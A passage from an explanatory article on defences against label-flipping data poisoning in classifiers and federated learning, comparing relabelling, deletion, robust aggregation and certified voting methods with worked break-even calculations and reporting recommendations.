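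In one of their networks, only one of the ten participants was poisoned, but it supplied a third of some participants' inputs, counting their own model. The weighted average was the most accurate method on this network when participants had entirely different classes, but robust rules did better when their data were similar. The reversal therefore also appears without a server, though the evidence comes from the same researchers and a similar attack.

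An independent experiment is less favourable to plain averaging. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) split MNIST among 50 clients and poisoned ten of them by changing all their labels to the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. The table gives the average final accuracy over five seeds, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Method | Moderately different data (0.5) | Very different data (0.1) |
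|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% ± 32.8 | 79.6% ± 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% ± 28.3 | 89.4% ± 10.4 |

Trimmed mean has the higher average in both columns, and its lead is larger when the data differ more. The Peng grid shows the opposite pattern. The poisoned share of clients is twice as high here, which may explain part of the difference. But the results vary too much between runs to rank the methods by their averages. Plain averaging has a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 32.8 points, so at least one of its five runs must have ended below 40%.

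Shrestha and Joshi also tested a method that weights each client's update according to a trust score. It reached 98.4% and 96.4% without excluding any client. However, the server calculated the trust scores with the help of 1,000 correctly labelled images, which the other two methods did not use.

Peng and colleagues give a single accuracy for each method in each cell, with no measure of spread. Some neighbouring cells differ sharply. For example, at p = 1, FABA scores 93.8% at β = 0.05 and 74.4% at β = 0.03. The small change in β could explain the difference, or the random split may have given the poisoned worker different digits.

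An experimenter also needs to measure the spread in each cell, because it can differ from one cell to another. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports standard deviations over five runs for a similar grid, with label flipping on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation for Bulyan, another robust rule, was 0.7 points when 10% of the clients were malicious and the data differed moderately between clients, but 10.4 points when 40% were malicious and the data differed more.

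Running all five methods on the 36-cell grid with each of five random splits would take 900 training runs. The map should then show a winner only where the interval for the difference excludes zero, and mark the other cells as inconclusive.

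## Explain why the winner changes, and choose a defence

FABA discards whole workers and FLORAL flips single labels, but each can do worse than the undefended baseline under a weak attack and better under a strong one. Both change the training even when there is no attack. That change loses some accuracy, so the defence helps only if it prevents a larger loss from the attack.

### Price and protection

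If A₀(p) and A_D(p) are the accuracies of the undefended and defended models at poisoned fraction p, then

price = A₀(0) − A_D(0)

protection(p) = [A₀(0) − A₀(p)] − [A_D(0) − A_D(p)].

A defence's clean loss is the accuracy it loses when there is no attack. Its protection is how much less damage the attack does to the defended model than to the undefended one. The defence's lead over the undefended model is its protection minus its clean loss, so the crossing point is the poisoned fraction at which protection equals clean loss.

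The table splits FLORAL's lead over the plain SVM in this way for the LFA attack on Moon. All figures are percentage points of final accuracy.

| Poisoned fraction | Damage to SVM | Damage to FLORAL | Protection | Price | FLORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 14.6 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 |

At 5%, FLORAL's loss on clean data explains only 0.2 points of its deficit. The rest arises because the attack hurt FLORAL more than it hurt the SVM, if the difference isn't noise. A defence can therefore lose almost nothing on clean data and still do worse than no defence under a light attack.

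Some curves never cross. If a defence doesn't lower accuracy on clean data and always gives some protection, it beats having no defence at every attack strength. If a defence does lower accuracy on clean data and the attack is too weak to do much harm, the defence may never make up the loss. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, random flips lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 points. A defence that lowered clean accuracy by one point would therefore have beaten having no defence only if the defended forest was more accurate when trained on flipped labels than on clean ones.

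A defence can also do worse than no defence at every attack strength. On IMDB, when there is no attack, relabelling scores 0.05 points below the plain SVM. It falls further behind at every attack level Bal and colleagues tested, and with 40% of the labels poisoned it scores 70.6% against the SVM's 85.8%.

### A worked example of relabelling

Suppose a detector flags 60% of the false labels in a two-class training set and 5% of the correct ones. The defender reverses every flagged label. The table shows the average result for 1,000 labels.

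| Labels flipped by the attacker | Corrected | Newly false | False after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 250 | 150 | 37.5 | 137.5 |

With 10 flipped labels, relabelling leaves about 54 false ones, more than five times as many as the attacker made. With 250, it leaves about 138, a reduction of almost half. The detector has the same error rates in both cases. But when few labels are false, nearly all the labels it examines are correct, so wrongly changing 5% of the correct labels adds more errors than correcting 60% of the false ones removes.

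Write t for the share of false labels that the detector catches and r for the share of correct labels that it wrongly flags. After relabelling, the share of false labels is

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)r.

Relabelling breaks even when this equals p, the share before relabelling. That gives (1 − p)r = pt, and therefore

p = r / (t + r).

When r is 5% and t is 60%, the break-even fraction is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. Halving r to 2.5% lowers it to 4%, while raising t to 90% with r still at 5% lowers it only to 5.3%. A defender who expects few false labels therefore gains more from avoiding false alarms than from raising t.

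The calculation counts every false label equally, but some reduce accuracy more than others. An attacker picks damaging ones, while a detector's mistakes may do less harm, especially if they fall where the two classes overlap and the labels carry little information. Relabelling could then start to improve accuracy at an attack strength below 7.7%.

### Deletion instead of relabelling

If the defender deletes the flagged points, each mistake removes a correct example but does not add a false label. With 10 flipped labels, deletion leaves 4 false labels among 944.5 points on average, so their share falls from 1% to 0.4%. With 250 flipped, it falls from 25% to 12.3%. This share falls at every poisoned fraction, as long as t is greater than r.

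The price of deletion is the lost data. With no attack, the defender throws away 50 good examples and gets nothing in return. To find a break-even point, suppose that one false label does as much harm as w correct labels do good. Deletion then helps when w·pt is greater than (1 − p)r, which gives a break-even fraction of

p = r / (wt + r).

At w = 1 this is 7.7% again, and at w = 6 it is 1.4%. For relabelling, w makes no difference, because each correction gains w + 1 units by replacing a harmful label with a useful one, and each mistake loses the same amount.

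Which of the two defences is better can also depend on w. Relabelling is better than deletion when p/(1 − p) exceeds wr/t. With w = 6 and the same detector, the best choice changes twice as p rises. Using no defence is best below 1.4%, deletion is best from 1.4% to 33%, and relabelling is best above 33%.

A backdoor experiment gives a rough idea of w. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels but teaches an image classifier to respond to a trigger. The attacker flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 to make the model classify trucks as deer whenever the trigger was present.

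The SPECTRE defence uses the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels to find suspicious examples. It deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images along with 1,445 poisoned ones, yet accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 89.5% to 90.9%. On average, each false label therefore lowered accuracy more than about six correct labels raised it. The ratio would differ in a smaller data set, where each correct example matters more.

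### Rates that change with the attack

The break-even formulas assume that the rates t and r stay the same at every attack strength and against every attacker. In practice both can change, and so can the best setting of the defence.

**The setting doesn't match the attack.** FLORAL did best with a small assumed budget on clean labels and a larger one under heavy poisoning. The best setting for defences that delete data also depends on the attack. SPECTRE's user must specify how many poisoned examples to look for, which a real defender doesn't know. Dey and Islam set it to delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total, when the attacker had changed only 1,500 labels. On an unpoisoned data set, all 10,000 deleted images would be correctly labelled.

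Dey and Islam's own method compares each image with the average image of each class, using features from a model that never saw the training labels. It deleted 2,981 images and achieved higher accuracy than SPECTRE (92.2% against 90.9%) and lower attack success (0.2% against 1.0%).

**The defence suits one kind of attack.** The relabelling method, built with LFA in mind, had the highest final accuracy on Moon under LFA at 25% poisoning but fell to near chance on MNIST under alfa-tilt. Dey and Islam found a similar reversal when they let the attacker see the defence. Their class-average method had protected the model better than a neighbour check, which tests whether each image's neighbours share its label. When the attacker designed flips to evade the class-average method, that method caught 1.4% of them and the neighbour check caught 58.5%.

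However, the better detector did not clearly produce a better model. In a related test, each defence deleted 5% of the data and Dey and Islam retrained the model three times. Attack success was 24.2% with the class-average method and 22.2% with the neighbour check, a difference too small to establish with three runs. After a point, catching more of the poison helped little, so t alone does not determine how much protection a defence gives.

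**More false labels can make detection easier or harder.** FABA probably finds a poisoned worker more easily when more of that worker's labels are false, because the worker's updates then stand out. Detection gets harder as false labels increase if the detector is trained on the same labels it is supposed to check.

Dey and Islam measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. They used the neighbour check on labels from an attack that relabelled dogs as cats. The AUROC was 0.546 with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and 0.995 with features from a network trained on correct labels. A real defender could not use that network, but features from a public image model that was not trained on the labels gave 0.967.

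**Correct labels can lose their local majority.** Paudice and colleagues expected flipped points to be outliers among correctly labelled neighbours. If the attacker flips enough points in one area, the correctly labelled points there become the outliers.

Suppose a defence gives each point the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. Suppose also that all five belong to the same class as the point, and that each neighbour's label is false with the same probability, independently of the others.

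| Chance that a neighbour's label is false | False labels corrected (t) | Correct labels overturned (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 31.7% | 68.3% |

Relabelling improves the labels in a region if fewer than 50% of them are false, and makes them worse if more than 50% are. An attacker can therefore make relabelling harmful in one region without poisoning half the data. If they flip 10% of all labels, and every flip is in a region with 15% of the points, two-thirds of the labels in that region become false.

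The Moon results under far-from-boundary flips fit this account. With 15% and 20% of the labels poisoned, relabelling had exactly the same accuracy as the plain SVM, both at its peak and at the end of training. The attack flips whole outlying regions, where the neighbours of a mislabelled point are mislabelled too, so relabelling probably changed very little.

### The same pattern among backdoor defences

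In *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) show how common these reversals are. They analysed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments. In most of the attacks they tested, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels. The attack succeeds if the trained model assigns the attacker's chosen label to a test image that contains the trigger.

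The table gives average attack success on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for five of the defences. Lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on ordinary test images when there was no attack.

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
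| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| CBD | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% | 44.1% |

Of the five defences, Metasift stops the most attacks at 0.5% and the fewest at 20%. It is a poor choice even at 0.5%, because a model with 12.6% accuracy is of little use however well it resists attacks. A test therefore has to report ordinary accuracy alongside attack success.

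I-BAU does better than PDB at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, and worse at 5% and 20%. This reversal may simply be due to a change in the mix of attacks rather than to the poisoning rate itself. One of the five attacks, Narcissus, poisons images of a single class without changing their labels. A whole class is only 1% of CIFAR-100, so Narcissus can't reach the higher rates and is missing from the averages at 5% and 20%.

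The order of CBD and PDB also reverses between 5% and 20%. That reversal is better evidence because neither average includes Narcissus. But some runs failed, and attack success varied widely across repeated runs at 0.5% for more than half of the defences.

These percentages do not apply to ordinary label poisoning, where false labels must outweigh correct ones on similar inputs. But the review shows that a ranking measured at one poisoning rate may not hold at another, even for defences that work in very different ways.

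### Voting with a guarantee

All the results so far come from particular attacks, and a different attack could do more damage. Some defences provide a guarantee, usually called a certificate, that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) get such a guarantee by training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote. They sort the training inputs by content, ignoring the labels, before distributing them among the parts. All the models can use features learned from the full set of inputs without labels, because the attacker has not changed the inputs.

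Changing an input's label does not move it to another part, so one flip affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two votes. A lead of v votes therefore survives any set of up to ⌊v/2⌋ flips if ties go to the leading class, and up to ⌊(v − 1)/2⌋ otherwise.

For example, suppose 38 of 50 models classify a review as positive and 12 as negative. After 12 flips, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, so the review is still positive. A thirteenth flip could produce a tie.

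The guarantee also holds when an attacker has already poisoned the labels. If the attacker flipped at most 12 labels, the correct labels are at most 12 flips from the ones the defender received, so training on the correct labels would have given the same prediction.

More parts allow larger leads, but each model learns from fewer labels. Levine and Feizi's results show the trade-off.

| Data and number of parts | Clean accuracy | Flips tolerated for at least half of the test images |
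|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raises the guarantee from 25 flips to 392. The guarantees also have a crossing point. With no flips, the 50-part version is more accurate. At 26 flips, the 1,000-part version still guarantees more than half of its predictions, but the 50-part version guarantees none, because even a unanimous vote of 50 models can tolerate only 25 flips.

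*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) had earlier produced guarantees with a different method, randomised smoothing, which Bal and colleagues compared with FLORAL. Because the classifier is linear, the method can calculate how models trained on randomly relabelled data would vote without training them all. On CIFAR-10 it tolerated 175 flips for half of the test images. On MNIST the figure was below 200, with clean accuracy under 60%.

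Levine and Feizi also tested a special version of their voting method on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. It classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and guaranteed all of those predictions against any 5,952 flips among the 13,007 labels (46%). FLORAL scored 83.0% and 78.8% on the same digits against two particular attacks with 25% of the labels poisoned. The experiments differ in their features and data splits, but the gap is large enough that any new test on these digits should include voting, which Bal and colleagues left out of their comparison.

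### Exact certificates

The voting guarantee can understate how many label flips a prediction can survive, because it assumes that one flip is enough to change any model's vote, when many models would need more. An exact certificate gives the true number of flips.

Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated such certificates for very wide neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). With a suitable training loss, an infinitely wide network behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. They turned the search for the worst set of flips into an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. However, the calculation becomes impractical beyond a few hundred training points.

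Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation much faster by choosing a very small C. If C is small enough, every training point gets the maximum weight whatever its label is. For two classes, and an SVM without the constant b, the prediction for an input x is then the sign of

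Σᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Each label now has a fixed influence. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the most influential supporting labels until the net influence changes sign, and counting those flips gives the certificate. For example, suppose four labels support a positive prediction with influences of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one label opposes it with 0.3. The net influence is 1.3. Flipping a label changes this total by twice the label's influence, so flipping the 0.5 label leaves 0.3, and then flipping a 0.4 label leaves −0.5. No single flip can change the prediction, but some pairs of flips can.

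Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used this information about single models to improve the guarantee for voting. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median guarantee for correctly classified images was 219 flips with the data divided into 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. In one MNIST test, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Dividing the data into more parts can therefore weaken the defence when each model already resists false labels well.

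The 219 flips are an improvement for that type of model, but Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 on CIFAR-10 with other models and 1,000 parts. The new certificates are also exact only for networks of unlimited width, and the small C can reduce clean accuracy.

Certificates give a lower bound on a defence's worst-case accuracy, and attack tests give an upper bound. Suppose that 70% of a model's test predictions are correct and certified against 100 label flips, and that the strongest attack tried with 100 flips lowers accuracy to 82%. The worst-case accuracy for 100 flips is then between 70% and 82%. Trying more attacks or using better certificates can narrow this range.

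FLORAL has only the upper figure. Mohgaonkar and colleagues count it among the defences that often rely on heuristics, and note that such defences have failed against adaptive attacks. The studies they cite for these failures are older than FLORAL, so they give a reason for concern but don't show that FLORAL has failed.

A certificate covers attacks only up to a certified number of label flips. Levine and Feizi's covers 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10, far below the 5% to 40% flipped in the FLORAL experiments. Above the certified number, the defence may still work, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

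### Choose when the attack is uncertain

A defender who knew the poisoned fraction could pick the method that is most accurate at that fraction. Usually they have only a rough idea of it, so the choice depends on how likely each fraction is.

Suppose the attacker will use LFA on data like Moon and will poison either 5% or 25% of the labels. FLORAL loses 1.3 points to the plain SVM in the first case and gains 8.1 in the second. If q is the probability of the heavier attack, FLORAL has the higher expected accuracy when

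8.1q > 1.3(1 − q),

so when q is above 1.3/9.4, or about 14%. In general, the break-even probability is the loss in the light case divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

A defender who can't put a probability on each level can use regret instead. A method's regret at one level is how far its accuracy falls below that of the best method there. The defender looks for the method whose largest regret is smallest. The table uses final accuracy under LFA on Moon, and the best method in each column comes from all eight that Bal and colleagues tested.

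| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| K-LID | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| LN-SVM | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Curie | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Plain SVM | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Relabelling (LS-SVM) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 8.7 |

FLORAL is the safest choice by this rule because it is never far behind the best method. It does not rank first at any of the four levels, so a list of winners would leave it out.

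The result also holds across all four attacks on Moon with the main kernel settings. FLORAL's largest regret rises to 5.2 points, under the alfa attack at 10%, compared with 10.2 for the plain SVM and 9.4 for relabelling.

### How far to trust these numbers

The accuracies are averages of five runs with no published spread. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of one point and the runs were independent, FLORAL's loss at 5% could be between about zero and 2.8 points. Even with the 8.1-point gain held fixed, the break-even probability would then range from zero to about 25%. This uncertainty wouldn't change the choice for a defender who thinks heavy poisoning has a 50% chance, but it could for one who puts the chance at 15%.

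FLORAL's largest regret is 7.1 points lower than the plain SVM's, a gap too large for noise of that size to explain. Its advantage over relabelling depends on relabelling's scores of 88.1% with no attack, which is doubtful, and 88.0% at 5%. If relabelling could reach 96.4% at both levels, as it did on clean data with another kernel setting, its largest regret would be 0.6 points, and it would be a safer choice than FLORAL.

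FLORAL may also look safer than it is, because Bal and colleagues may have picked the best value of k at each attack level for LFA, as they did in their main experiment. If so, the largest regret for any single value of k could be higher. A fair calculation gives each value of k its own row.

### What an average over levels assumes

Papers sometimes summarise a sweep by averaging a method's accuracy over all the levels. Under LFA on Moon, the averages are 94.0% for FLORAL, 92.7% for K-LID and 91.9% for the plain SVM. Averaging treats the four levels, including no attack, as equally likely, but few developers would expect a 75% chance of an attack and a 25% chance that someone has poisoned a quarter of the labels.

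The experimenter sets these probabilities, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing which levels to test. Three of the six IMDB levels are 30% or higher, so an equal average gives those levels half of the weight. Adding levels of 1%, 2% and 3% would favour methods that lose little accuracy when no labels are poisoned, even though the methods themselves would be the same.

It is better to state the assumed probability of each attack level, including no attack. If an attack is equally likely to be at any of the three LFA levels, FLORAL beats the plain SVM on average when the chance of an attack is above about 6%. If nearly all attacks poison 5% of the labels, the SVM is better however likely an attack is.

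### What to report

Readers can apply their own probabilities only if a paper gives them enough to work with. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss what the defence does to a model when there is no attack, so their readers cannot calculate its price. A useful report on a label-poisoning defence includes:

- the accuracy of every method in every run, at every attack strength, including zero and including the undefended baseline
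- the number of flipped labels, the size of the training set and the share flipped in each class
- the rule for choosing the flips, and whether the attacker knew the defence
- results for each fixed setting of the defence across all levels, with the data and the number of attempts behind the choice of setting
- the number of false labels corrected and of correct labels changed or deleted, if the defence edits the training set
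- any certified accuracy, with the number of flips it covers and its assumptions about what the attacker can change
- the training time with and without the defence
- the weights behind any average over attack strengths
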